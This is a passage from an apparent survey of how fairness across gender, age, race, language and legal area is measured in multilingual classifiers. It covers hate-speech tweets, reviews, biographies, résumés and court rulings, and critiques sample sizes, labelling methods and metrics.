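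To reduce the margin to 5 points, an evaluator would need about 645 hateful tweets by each gender. If hateful tweets were as common as in the Portuguese collection, the test set would need about 6,300 tweets, more than three times the size of that whole collection. An evaluator can also reduce the margin without collecting more tweets, by dividing the existing ones into several parts and testing on each in turn, always training on the rest. Every tweet then counts towards the result, and the Portuguese margin falls to about 11 points.

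This would also help with a mismatch between the training and test sets in the Portuguese data that both later papers use. Huang and colleagues describe a random split, but one gender wrote 84% of the training tweets and only 37% of the test tweets, and hateful tweets make up 18% of the training set and 48% of the test set. A random split would almost never produce such differences. They could themselves create or hide a gap, because a classifier trained on these data is tested on a very different mix of authors and tweets.

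### Testing on the same 86 Polish authors

Polish has the most tweets of any non-English language but by far the fewest authors, with an average of 127 tweets per account. Since Huang and colleagues split the data by tweet rather than by author, nearly every account probably has tweets in both the training and the test set. A classifier can learn the favourite topics and insults of particular people and then be tested on those same people, so its results may be a poor guide to how it would treat authors who weren't in the training data.

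Tweets from the same account are also not independent. If errors on harmless tweets by the same author have a correlation of 0.1, and each account has about 17 harmless test tweets, the standard correction for grouped data makes the margin of error for the false positive rate about 1.6 times as wide. It can be wider still if a few accounts posted a large share of the tweets.

The number of tweets can be misleading when few people wrote them. Shao and colleagues tested race in Polish and found a gap of 6 points. The smaller group, non-white users, has 2,314 labelled tweets, but these come from only about nine of the 86 accounts by Face++'s estimate, so the gap may reflect the habits of one or two people.

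An evaluator could solve the first problem by keeping all of an author's tweets on the same side of the split. Huang and colleagues said they would not release user IDs, to protect privacy, but a scrambled ID that shows only which tweets share an author would be enough. There would still be too few authors, since a 15% test set would have just 13.

### Smaller gaps from filters that stop working

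Later papers have used the corpus mainly to test ways of making classifiers fairer. Some of the fairness improvements they report are hard to distinguish from the results of a classifier that no longer detects hate speech.

The toolkit of Delaney and colleagues gives each group its own threshold for calling a tweet hateful. In Portuguese, this cut the gender gap from 17 points to 1, but accuracy fell from 61% to 52%. The test set has 163 tweets with a gender label, 84 of them harmless. The adjusted filter classified 85 tweets correctly, only one more than a filter that flagged nothing, which would have no gender gap.

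Shao and colleagues instead remove information about a trait from the numbers a pretrained model uses to represent each text. They find the directions in these numbers that vary with gender, first across all the languages together and then in each one, and erase them. For Polish, the gender gap fell from 11.6 points to zero, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. However, about 87% of the gender-labelled Polish test tweets are harmless, so a filter that flags nothing would be almost as accurate. The miss rate for each gender is needed to tell whether the filter had stopped flagging tweets, because accuracy and the gap don't show this.

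Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, call this effect "false fairness". One of the methods they tried had the smallest average gender gap, 0.029, but its average AUC was 0.52, close to random guessing.

### Scoring several languages together

Lin and colleagues did not collect new data. They proposed four measures for a single classifier that handles several languages, and tried them on the Twitter corpus:

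- The first is the equality difference for false positives in each language. It does not count missed hate speech.
- The pooled score puts the tweets of all languages together before calculating the equality difference.
- A third score compares performance between languages, by adding up the distance of each language's F1 score from the average.
- "Strategy destructiveness" is meant to show whether reducing one bias, such as gender bias, increases another, such as age bias.

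The pooled score can hide unfairness. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 12% of women's harmless tweets and 8% of men's in Spanish, but the reverse in Italian. With equal numbers of tweets, both genders have a pooled rate of 10%, so the score is zero even though the filter is unfair in both languages. In the Twitter corpus, the score would mostly reflect English, because 78% of the tweets are in English.

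The formula for strategy destructiveness seems to contain a mistake:

$$SD = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} \min(MED_o^{new} - MED_o,\ 0)$$

$O$ is the set of other traits, and $MED_o$ is the first measure for trait $o$, taken before and after the correction. When the bias for a trait increases, the difference is positive and the minimum is zero, so the formula omits the increases it should count. Using the maximum instead would match the description.

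Lin and colleagues provide weak evidence that training one classifier on all five languages makes it fairer. They report that this lowered the average age score from 0.092 to 0.065, and that their own method lowered it to 0.054. But in each language, their age and gender results for the combined classifier are identical to four decimal places, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

The third measure is the most useful addition because the usual equality differences do not show whether a filter works far worse in Portuguese than in English. A filter can do so even if it treats women and men equally within each language. But each language in the corpus comes from a different collection with its own annotation rules, so a low Portuguese score may be partly because the Portuguese tweets are harder to label.

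### Reviews by people who stated their gender

Much larger datasets exist for a less sensitive task. Trustpilot is a Danish website where customers rate companies from one to five stars, and users can give their age, gender and location in their profile. *User review sites as a resource for large-scale sociolinguistic studies* (Hovy, Johannsen and Søgaard, 2015) proposed such sites as a source of text with information about the writers. *You Are What You Write* (2022), a paper on privacy, describes their Trustpilot collection. The reviews date from 2008 to 2015, and users supplied the demographic details, although researchers inferred some missing ones.

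*Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification* (Xiaolei Huang, 2022) uses these reviews alongside the tweets, so it covers French, German and Danish as well as the Italian, Portuguese and Spanish that the 2023 survey lists. Its hate-speech data come from the existing Twitter corpus, so the two papers provide only one dataset for gender in Italian and Portuguese.

The review task is to predict whether a customer gave more or fewer than three stars, leaving out reviews with exactly three. Its labels have an advantage over hate speech labels because they come from the writer's own rating rather than from an annotator who may judge groups differently.

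Xiaolei Huang trained classifiers with two sets of features, one general and one specific to the writer's gender. The idea is that patterns typical of women or men end up in the gender-specific set. In use, the classifier relies only on the general set, so it doesn't need to know who wrote a text. The table shows the sum of the two equality differences, in percentage points, for a classifier based on BERT:

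| Language | Texts | Number | Ordinary classifier | With separate gender features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | Reviews | 882,080 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| French | Reviews | 324,358 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| German | Reviews | 115,367 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Spanish | Tweets | 4,831 | 15.6 | 10.1 |
| Italian | Tweets | 2,361 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Portuguese | Tweets | 1,852 | 19.9 | 9.0 |

The scores fell in every language, but the large improvement in Portuguese could be luck, because its test set has only about 185 tweets, around 41 of them hateful. The reviews support firmer conclusions. If a classifier misread 30% of negative reviews, the margin of error for the gap between women and men would be about 2 percentage points in Danish, 4 in French and 6 in German.

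The paper also tested a method that hides gendered words, using a list translated from English. Xiaolei Huang concludes that such translations can work in other languages. They often did on the reviews, but the BERT classifier's score worsened on the tweets, rising from 12.9 to 23.2 in Italian and from 19.9 to 26.4 in Portuguese. There were too few tweets to prove that the method does harm, but these results are no evidence that it helps.

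Researchers could also use the reviews to test fairness across age groups. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023) compares writers under 35 with writers over 45, but only in English. Leaving out the ten years between them makes the groups more distinct than splitting at the median age would. Johannsen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Cross-lingual syntactic variation over age and gender*, found differences in sentence structure between age groups and between women and men that hold across several languages. A classifier could respond to these differences even in texts that never mention the writer's age or gender.

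The reviews can't replace the hate-speech data, because a classifier that is equally accurate on women's and men's complaints about a parking charge may still delete more of one group's harmless political posts. Predicting the wrong star rating also does the reviewer little harm.

### Reputation as a protected attribute

Shao and colleagues created the MSEFair dataset from the English, Russian and Portuguese versions of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It has 11,856 Russian and 8,352 Portuguese posts. The task is to predict whether a post is helpful (at least four upvotes) or unhelpful (no upvotes).

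MSEFair's protected attribute, the trait that should not affect the result, is the author's reputation on the site. Shao and colleagues compare the top 1% of users with the bottom 98%. They call the attribute "verified" because the site publishes the scores. The labels are more certain than guesses from a photo, but reputation isn't a demographic trait. Users earn it through their contributions, and it does not show their gender, age or origin. MSEFair therefore cannot be used to test a Russian classifier for unfairness to any demographic group.

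Reputation also depends largely on upvotes, which determine whether a post counts as helpful. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes reputation and helpfulness hard to separate. A classifier that rates posts by high-reputation users more highly may therefore be right to do so. When they removed reputation information from a multilingual version of BERT, the gap on the Portuguese posts fell from 16 points to 1, but accuracy fell from 78% to 59%.

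MSEFair is useful for testing methods under difficult conditions, with text that Russian speakers wrote rather than translations from English. It also uses 70% of its posts for testing, which avoids the small test sets of the Twitter corpus. A demographic dataset could use a similar split, particularly now that many classifiers start from a pretrained model and need fewer training examples.

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, recommends that developers routinely report error rates by demographic group, which still requires demographic data. It also warns that researchers often collect posts by searching for keywords, which yields many posts about migrants, for example, but few about caste in Indian languages. Labelling the collected posts with their authors' demographics would not supply the posts that the search missed.

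### Self-report, photos, names and text

Each way of finding out an author's traits has its own errors, and they affect the measured gap differently.

Self-report is the best source for traits that depend on identity, such as gender, ethnicity or religion. Its main weakness is that many people leave the field empty. If users who state their age write differently from those who don't, the result applies only to users who state it. Some users also give false answers, and a form that offers only "male" and "female" excludes everyone else.

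A photo shows what a person looks like to a piece of software. Huang and colleagues checked Face++ on 50 users in each language by asking three crowd workers to judge each profile picture. Face++ agreed with the majority in 82.8% of cases for age, 88.4% for race and 94.4% for gender. Accuracy varied by language:

| Language | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| Polish | 98% | 96% | 88% |
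| Portuguese | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| Spanish | 90% | 82% | 76% |

These figures measure agreement about the person in the picture, who may not be the user. If a user's picture shows a film star, Face++ and the workers can agree on the star's demographics and all be wrong about the user's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' answers are not ground truth. Shao and colleagues nevertheless call the corpus's labels reliable because the labels come from user profiles.

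Face++ estimates that about 98% of the Italian users are white, so labelling everyone white would be about as accurate as Face++, which scored 96% for race. A sample of 50 would include about one non-white user, too few to show whether Face++ recognises them.

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the two groups. If the groups are equally large, and a share $e$ of each has the wrong label for reasons unrelated to the filter's mistakes, then:

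$$\text{Measured gap} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true gap}$$

If the crowd workers were right, $e$ is 0.24 for age in Spanish, so the measured gap is about half the true one. A real difference of 20 points between younger and older users would appear as roughly 10. For gender in Spanish, where the error is 10%, a 20-point difference would appear as 16. Errors that are more common in one group can distort the result in either direction, and Huang and colleagues warn that face-analysis software may make such errors.

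Photos also affect who is in the data, because users without a visible face get no label for age, race or gender. People who hide their identity online may write differently from those who show it, and some may hide it because they belong to a group that attracts abuse.

Names are another common source of demographic labels. They are available for more users than photos are, but the same name can suggest different genders in different countries. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so an Italian man named Andrea who writes in German may be labelled as a woman. Many users also go by nicknames that give no demographic information. A surname may suggest where a family comes from, but it is weak evidence of a person's own ethnicity or religion.

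Inferring authors' traits from their posts is the least suitable method for a fairness test, because the same words determine both the group and the filter's decision. Suppose software labels authors as young whenever they use certain slang, and the filter tends to flag that slang. The test will show a large age gap even if half of those authors are over 50, because it has measured how the filter treats slang.

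Huang and colleagues avoided the tweets for this reason. In their English data, which they labelled from photos, two offensive words were more typical of white authors. Earlier research that inferred race from text had linked the same words to Black authors. The method of labelling can therefore reverse a result, but this doesn't prove that the photo labels are correct, since Face++ makes mistakes too.

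The best way to build a new dataset would be to ask authors for their demographics and invite them to contribute their posts. Labels inferred from photos or names could then be compared with the authors' answers to show how much the inferred labels change the measured gap between groups. Asking authors would cost more than collecting public posts, and those who agree may not be typical.

### What EU law allows

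The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, restricts the use of some demographic data more than others. Gender, age and country of residence are ordinary personal data, which researchers need a legal basis to collect. The regulation generally forbids processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and scientific research under a law that provides safeguards.

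These rules also apply to guessed traits. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation from them. A race label that software derives from a profile photo would very likely count too. Deleting the user's name may not make a post anonymous, because a search for its exact words may lead back to the account.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on to others, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends. These conditions suit an internal test better than a public dataset that other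 researchers can check.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and assisting judges, but not moderating social media posts. The permission in Article 10(5), as adopted, therefore covers a classifier that ranks job applicants but not an ordinary hate-speech filter. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and delaying the rules for high-risk ones, so the current text may differ.

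Another part of the Act could affect labels from photos. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of systems that sort individual people by race, religion or sexual orientation using biometric data, such as facial features. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of images, but the exemption may not cover a project like the Twitter corpus, because the race label is attached to a person's posts and not just to an image. Explicit consent and self-reported traits would avoid this uncertainty.

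## Biographies labelled with the subject's gender

Recruitment software classifies people using texts such as CVs and online profiles. Researchers test for gender bias in such systems with a simplified task in which a classifier uses a short biography to pick the person's occupation from a fixed list.

Labels are easier to obtain for this task than for Twitter users. The biography usually states both the occupation and the gender, so there is no need to guess the gender from a photo.

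### How Zhao and colleagues built the dataset

The method comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations. For *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Zhao and colleagues extended it to Spanish, French and German, and called the result Multilingual BiosBias. They worked in three steps:

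1. They searched pages from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for the pattern "NAME is an OCCUPATION-TITLE". The search covered masculine and feminine job titles, such as *doctor* and *doctora* in Spanish.
2. They took each person's gender from pronouns in the biography, such as "he" or "she".
3. They removed names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr." and "Ms.", so that a classifier could not use them.

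| Language | Biographies | Occupations | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 397,907 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 82,863 | 72 | 2.7 |
| French | 59,490 | 27 | 2.5 |
| German | 12,976 | 27 | 3.5 |

The second step is less reliable in Spanish. Spanish speakers usually leave out the subject pronoun, and *su* means both "his" and "her", so a biography may contain no gendered pronoun at all. In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) collected the biographies again and trained a simple classifier to recognise the subject's gender. It agreed with the labels for 99.3% of the English biographies and 97.5% of the French ones, but only 86.0% of the Spanish ones, although Spanish marks gender in many words. Some of the Spanish labels may therefore be wrong. As with the photo labels, such errors usually make a gap look smaller.

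### The average gap per occupation

Zhao and colleagues calculate the classifier's accuracy for women and men in each occupation, take the absolute difference, and average it over all occupations:

$$|\text{Diff}| = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} |A_{o,w} - A_{o,m}|$$

Here $O$ is the set of occupations, and $A_{o,w}$ and $A_{o,m}$ are the shares of women and men in occupation $o$ whom the classifier labels correctly.

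This score can be large even when overall accuracy is the same for women and men. Imagine a test with two occupations:

| | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 20 points |
| Nurses | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 20 points |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The two gaps cancel out in overall accuracy, but not in the average of absolute gaps, which is 20 points. The average also weights every occupation equally, so a rare occupation with a large gap counts as much as a common one.

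Like the equality difference, the score does not show the direction of a gap. It also does not distinguish between types of mistake, so a classifier that labels a female surgeon as a physician gets the same score as one that labels her as a nurse. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) provides some evidence on direction in English. It put 470 first names into the same biographies and found that language models recognised an occupation more often when the name's gender matched the stereotype. The same experiment would be harder in French, because a man's name in a woman's biography would clash with the feminine words around it.

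### The 2020 results with multilingual BERT

Zhao and colleagues tested classifiers based on the multilingual version of BERT. They also tried cross-lingual transfer, which means training a classifier on labelled text in one language and using it in another. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Language | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Average gap | Average gap after transfer from English |
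|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.54% | 83.01% | 7.31 | — |
| Spanish | 65.79% | 68.82% | 4.16 | 5.48 |
| German | 73.68% | 72.28% | 4.89 | 7.51 |
| French | 78.80% | 79.35% | 8.75 | 8.97 |

French has the largest average gap, although its overall accuracies for women and men are only 0.55 points apart. The average gap rises after transfer in all three languages. Zhao and colleagues trained the transferred classifiers on some biographies in the target language as well as on English ones, so this was not a test of classifiers trained only on English.

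The test sets were small. The published German accuracies are consistent with a test set of 152 women and 386 men, since 73.68% for women is 112 of 152 and 72.28% for men is 279 of 386. The French accuracies are consistent with 585 women and 1,259 men, and the Spanish ones with 1,213 women and about 2,900 men.

Only eleven occupations have at least 200 biographies in all four languages. If the test biographies were split equally among those eleven, a perfectly fair classifier would still show an average gap of about 4 points in Spanish, 5 in French and 11 in German by chance. The Spanish gap is therefore not evidence of unfairness, and chance may explain much of the French gap. The German gap is well below the chance level, perhaps because the German score covers fewer occupations. The increases after transfer are also too small to show that transfer makes classifiers less fair.

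Results varied even more with static word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word with one fixed list of numbers. On the same German biographies, the gap ranged from 6.5 to 15.4 points depending on which embeddings the classifier used, and it mostly rose and fell with the paper's separate bias score for the embeddings themselves.

### Later results on the same biographies

Later researchers have worked with different versions of the dataset. Gonen and colleagues could not find the biographies online, so they reran the original collection scripts. They got too few German biographies to use. After dropping occupations with fewer than 500 biographies, they had 46,931 biographies in Spanish and 42,773 in French.

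*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) used a stricter minimum of 1,000 women and 1,000 men per occupation. Only six of the 69 Spanish occupations and four of the 27 French ones met it. With 1,000 people of each gender and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error for the accuracy gap between women and men in one occupation is about 3.5 percentage points. Only a few occupations therefore have enough biographies to give a reliable result individually.

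Shao and colleagues used eight pretrained models and a much larger French test set of 16,478 biographies. For every model, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates was larger in French than in English, ranging from 16 to 26 points in French and from 12 to 15 in English. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, the gap was 25.0 points in French and 13.7 in English. These figures are not comparable with those from 2020 because the classifiers and test sets differ. Shao and colleagues also report a gap of 26.8 points for a third language, which they call German in the results but Spanish in the data description.

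They then erased gender with the method they had used on the tweets. When they used French biographies to identify what to erase, Llama's French gap fell from 25.0 to 19.3 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they used English biographies instead, the French gap was 25.1 points.

Gonen and colleagues had found a likely reason. Multilingual BERT represents gender partly in a way shared across languages and partly in a way specific to each one. A gender classifier trained on English correctly identified the subject's gender in 96% of French biographies. But after the researchers removed the gender information learned from English, a French classifier still identified gender correctly 95% of the time. A developer who corrects a model in English therefore can't assume that the correction works in French.

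### Gender in word endings

Deleting pronouns hides much less in French, Spanish and German than in English. Consider this sentence from an imaginary biography:

*Née à Lyon, elle est devenue directrice du service et s'est spécialisée en chirurgie infantile.*

The French sentence means "Born in Lyon, she became head of the department and specialised in children's surgery." Removing "she" hides the surgeon's gender in English, but removing *elle* from the French still leaves four feminine words: *née*, *devenue*, *directrice* and *spécialisée*. For a man, they would be *né*, *devenu*, *directeur* and *spécialisé*.

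The English and French tests therefore measure different things. With the pronouns gone, an English classifier has only indirect clues to gender, such as topics and wording, while a French one can detect it from the grammar. A larger gap in French may mean the classifier has more information about gender, not that it relies on stronger stereotypes. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a paper on Dutch, cites earlier research on German that similarly found that most of the measured gender bias came from gendered word forms rather than social stereotypes.

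In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues at Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, directly measured the effect of gendered wording. They used a language model to write 4,019 profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, and made a second version of 669 of them that differed only in gendered wording. Eleven search models then ranked the profiles for each of 200 project descriptions. The task is ranking rather than classification, but it is closer to recruitment than guessing occupations is.

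The table shows how stable the top ten was for three of the models. Of the cases in which at least one twin reached the top ten, it gives the share in which both did:

| Model | English | Dutch | French | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

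E5 base almost always ranked the masculine version higher in French, Spanish and German. Arctic Embed did not strongly favour either version, although its top ten also changed. Some of this instability may have little to do with gender, because the two versions differ in more words in French than in English, and any small edits can move a profile up or down. Testing the same number of edits unrelated to gender would help separate the two effects. The perfect Dutch scores may also mean little, since Jouanneau and colleagues suspect that the two Dutch versions were nearly identical.

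*Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) provides a simpler test, with masculine and feminine job titles in four languages. All the multilingual models tested showed some gender bias.

### Résumés in German and Japanese

One remedy is to neutralise gendered words as well as pronouns. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tried this on German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They combined each of 30 anonymous applicant profiles with 40 names and had every language model write the 1,200 resulting résumés. They then removed the names and changed words such as *Beraterin* (female consultant) to *Berater*.

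A simple classifier could still predict whether the original name was a man's or a woman's. Its accuracy was 87.7% on résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 82.5% on those by GPT-4o-mini and 67.0% on those by Qwen3 8B, compared with 50% for guessing. The most predictive word was the gender-neutral *Fachkraft* (specialist), which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered alternative *Fachmann* instead, and Gemini tended to use *Profi*.

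The models wrote these differences into otherwise identical careers. Real biographies probably contain more clues to gender, because women's and men's careers and interests also differ. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether a hiring system would treat the résumés differently.

Japanese nouns and adjectives have no grammatical gender, so removing the name from a Japanese résumé doesn't leave gendered word endings behind, as it would in French. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 English résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female first names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing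 the name eliminated almost the whole effect.

The preference for women matches recent results in English. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 13 models and found that ten favoured female candidates, two showed no clear preference, and only the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. But the Japanese résumés were converted from English ones, so they may differ from what Japanese applicants write. Neither test includes a correct answer for who should get the job, so they can show that a name changes a score, but not whether a model misses more qualified women than qualified men.

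### People and languages the biographies leave out

Multilingual BiosBias has only two genders, because its labels come from pronouns such as "he" and "she". An evaluator cannot use it to test how a classifier treats non-binary people. The Malt profiles have the same limit.

The biographies also cover only people someone has described online. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that these people differ from the overall workforce, but consider this unlikely to undermine their findings. The difference matters more for someone choosing a recruitment tool. The French occupations with at least 200 biographies include filmmaker, rapper and DJ, but not cleaner, cook or driver. The Spanish list is broader and includes cooks, farmers and mechanics.

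Gender is the only labelled demographic attribute, so the score would not show whether a classifier recognises white and Black women equally badly or recognises only one group well. The German résumés add a comparison of German and Turkish names, but the classifier could barely distinguish them, with an accuracy of 50% to 52% for the same three models.

In many languages, researchers may not find enough biographies. Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, found no suitable ones in Common Crawl for Hindi, Bengali or Telugu, so they translated English biographies with Google Translate. The average gaps were 6.8 points in Hindi, 7.6 in Bengali, and 7.5 in both Telugu and English. All four sets describe the same people, so the similar gaps are no evidence that a classifier would treat women equally well in biographies originally written in Hindi.

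## Court decisions and other professional text

A court judgment describes the facts of a case and records the ruling. Researchers can hide the ruling and train a classifier to predict it from the facts, so they do not have to pay annotators. Hospital notes allow the same approach, with a nurse's or doctor's decision as the label. But judges and nurses can be unfair, and a classifier that copies their decisions perfectly will copy the unfairness.

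### The four datasets in FairLex

Chalkidis and colleagues built FairLex from four sets of court cases. In each set, the classifier is trained on older cases and tested on newer ones, which matches how a legal tool would be used in practice.

| Court | Language | What the classifier predicts | Training cases | Development cases | Test cases | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | English | Which articles of the human rights convention a state violated, if any | 9,000 (2001–16) | 1,000 (2016–17) | 1,000 (2017–19) | Accused state; applicant's gender and age |
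| US Supreme Court | English | Which of 14 subject areas the case belongs to | 7,400 (1946–82) | 914 (1982–91) | 931 (1991–2016) | Type of respondent; liberal or conservative decision |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | German, French, Italian | Whether the court approves a request, at least in part | 59,700 (2000–14) | 8,200 (2015–16) | 17,400 (2017–20) | Language, region, legal area |
| Chinese criminal courts | Chinese | Which of six bands the prison term falls into | 80,000 (2013–17) | 12,000 (2017–18) | 12,000 (2018) | Defendant's gender; region of the court |

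*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) contains about 50,000 Swiss court cases in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. Its attributes describe each case and not the people in it, so an evaluator can compare cases by language but not by the gender of the people involved.

The Chinese cases come from a collection of more than a million. The labels for gender and region come from *Equality before the Law* (2021), a study of whether Chinese courts judge different groups consistently. The six bands range from no prison term to more than ten years. The defendant's gender, recorded as male or female, is the only personal trait FairLex covers in a language other than English.

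Researchers might be able to add gender labels to the Swiss cases, because German-language judgments usually call the person appealing *Beschwerdeführer* or *Beschwerdeführerin*, and French ones *recourant* or *recourante*, depending on gender. They would also have to separate people from companies and public bodies. Chalkidis and colleagues used similar clues, such as "he" and "Mrs", to label the European cases, but 37% of the training cases have no gender label. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for language models, reports that labelling the same judgments with a language model cut the share with unknown gender from 38.6% to 15.1%.

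### Scores by language, legal area and gender

Chalkidis and colleagues score each group with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible ruling. A rare ruling therefore counts as much as a common one. In most of the Swiss groups, about a fifth of the test cases have the rarer ruling. A program that always predicted the more common ruling would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be about 44%.

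Their main classifiers are small pretrained models that they trained further on legal text. These are the results outside English:

| Dataset | Group | Share of training cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss, by language | French | 35% | 70.6 |
| | German | 60% | 68.2 |
| | Italian | 5% | 65.2 |
| Swiss, by legal area | Penal law | 25% | 83.4 |
| | Social law | 20% | 70.8 |
| | Civil law | 24% | 66.4 |
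| | Public law | 31% | 56.9 |
| Chinese, by gender | Men | 92% | 60.3 |
| | Women | 8% | 60.1 |

Scores also varied by region, from 63.9 to 73.6 in the Swiss data and from 56.4 (Sichuan) to 66.8 (Beijing) in the Chinese data. The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the Beijing and Sichuan scores for two Swiss regions, but its results table has the correct Swiss scores.

The largest gap by far is between areas of law. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that Swiss penal rulings are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. Such a gap can still affect some people more than others. For example, disputes over residence permits fall under public law, so a tool that is weak in public law would serve foreign nationals badly even if it were equally accurate for everyone within each legal area.

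The classifier's scores for Chinese men and women are almost the same, but the data include too few women to measure a small gap reliably. If women are also 8% of the test cases, about 960 cases involve women, and only about 30 of those have the ruling that the classifier predicts worst. That ruling counts for a sixth of the women's score, so one more correct prediction among those 30 cases would raise the score by about half a point, which is more than the gap between men and women.

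Macro-F1 also does not measure the direction of mistakes. A classifier could predict prison terms that are too long for women and too short for men, yet have the same score for both.

### Group disparity

To summarise the differences between groups in a single number, Chalkidis and colleagues use the standard deviation of the group scores, which they call group disparity:

$$GD = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(F_i - \bar{F}\right)^2}$$

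$G$ is the number of groups, $F_i$ is the macro-F1 of group $i$, and $\bar{F}$ is the average of the group scores. For the three Swiss languages, the average is 68.0, and the scores differ from it by 2.6, 0.2 and −2.8 points:

$$GD = \sqrt{\frac{2.6^2 + 0.2^2 + (-2.8)^2}{3}} \approx 2.2$$

The same calculation gives about 9.5 for the four legal areas. With two groups, the group disparity is half the gap, which gives 0.1 for Chinese men and women, but Chalkidis and colleagues report 0.6. They trained each classifier five times and may have averaged the disparities of those runs, with women ahead in some runs and men in others.

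Unlike the equality difference, group disparity does not grow just because there are more groups. In the earlier example, with error rates of 12% and 8%, the standard deviation is two percentage points for the two genders and also for the six nationalities. Neither measure shows which group does worst.

### Small groups and methods for closing the gaps

Chalkidis and colleagues found that the group with the fewest training cases had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes in FairLex, or five if the 0.2-point gap between Chinese men and women counts. In the Swiss data, Italian has the fewest training cases of any language and the lowest score, but public law has the lowest score of any legal area despite having the most training cases.

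The gap between French and Italian also depends on the type of case. The classifier scored 82.4 in French and 69.4 in Italian on penal law, but 57.4 and 56.2 on public law. A developer who wants to help Italian speakers could therefore start by collecting more Italian penal cases.

Chalkidis and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to make scores more equal, and none worked reliably. One of them, Group DRO, gives more weight during training to the groups on which the classifier does worst. Its results outside English were mixed:

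| Attribute | Group disparity, ordinary training | Group disparity, Group DRO | Lowest group score, ordinary training | Lowest group score, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss language | 2.1 | 0.6 | 65.0 | 69.9 |
| Swiss legal area | 9.6 | 5.6 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
| Swiss region | 2.9 | 4.2 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| Chinese gender | 0.6 | 1.3 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The method worked as intended for languages. For legal areas, it narrowed the gap mainly by making the classifier worse, as some methods did with the hate-speech filters. The average score fell from 69.4 to 57.5, and even the lowest-scoring area's score dropped.

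### Past rulings as correct answers

FairLex counts a prediction as correct if it matches the court's decision. For example, a court might grant bail to 60 of 100 Hindu applicants and 40 of 100 Muslim applicants with equally strong cases. A classifier that predicted all 200 rulings correctly would have perfect accuracy for both groups and zero group disparity, yet it would deny bail to 20 more Muslims than Hindus. A fairer classifier that granted bail to 50 applicants in each group would score lower on accuracy because it would contradict at least ten rulings per group.

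The Chinese data suggest that a classifier can be almost equally accurate for men and women even when the rulings themselves sentence them unequally. *Equality before the Law* used prediction models trained on different groups' cases as simulated judges and measured how much their judgments disagreed. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, that study found severe gaps between genders, especially for serious crimes. The FairLex classifier was still almost equally accurate for both.

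Past rulings also go out of date. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) cites Czech government figures on custody after divorce. Courts gave sole custody to the mother in 86.6% of cases in 2012 but 64.5% in 2024, while the share in which both parents received custody rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. A classifier trained on the older judgments would learn a stronger preference for mothers than courts now show.

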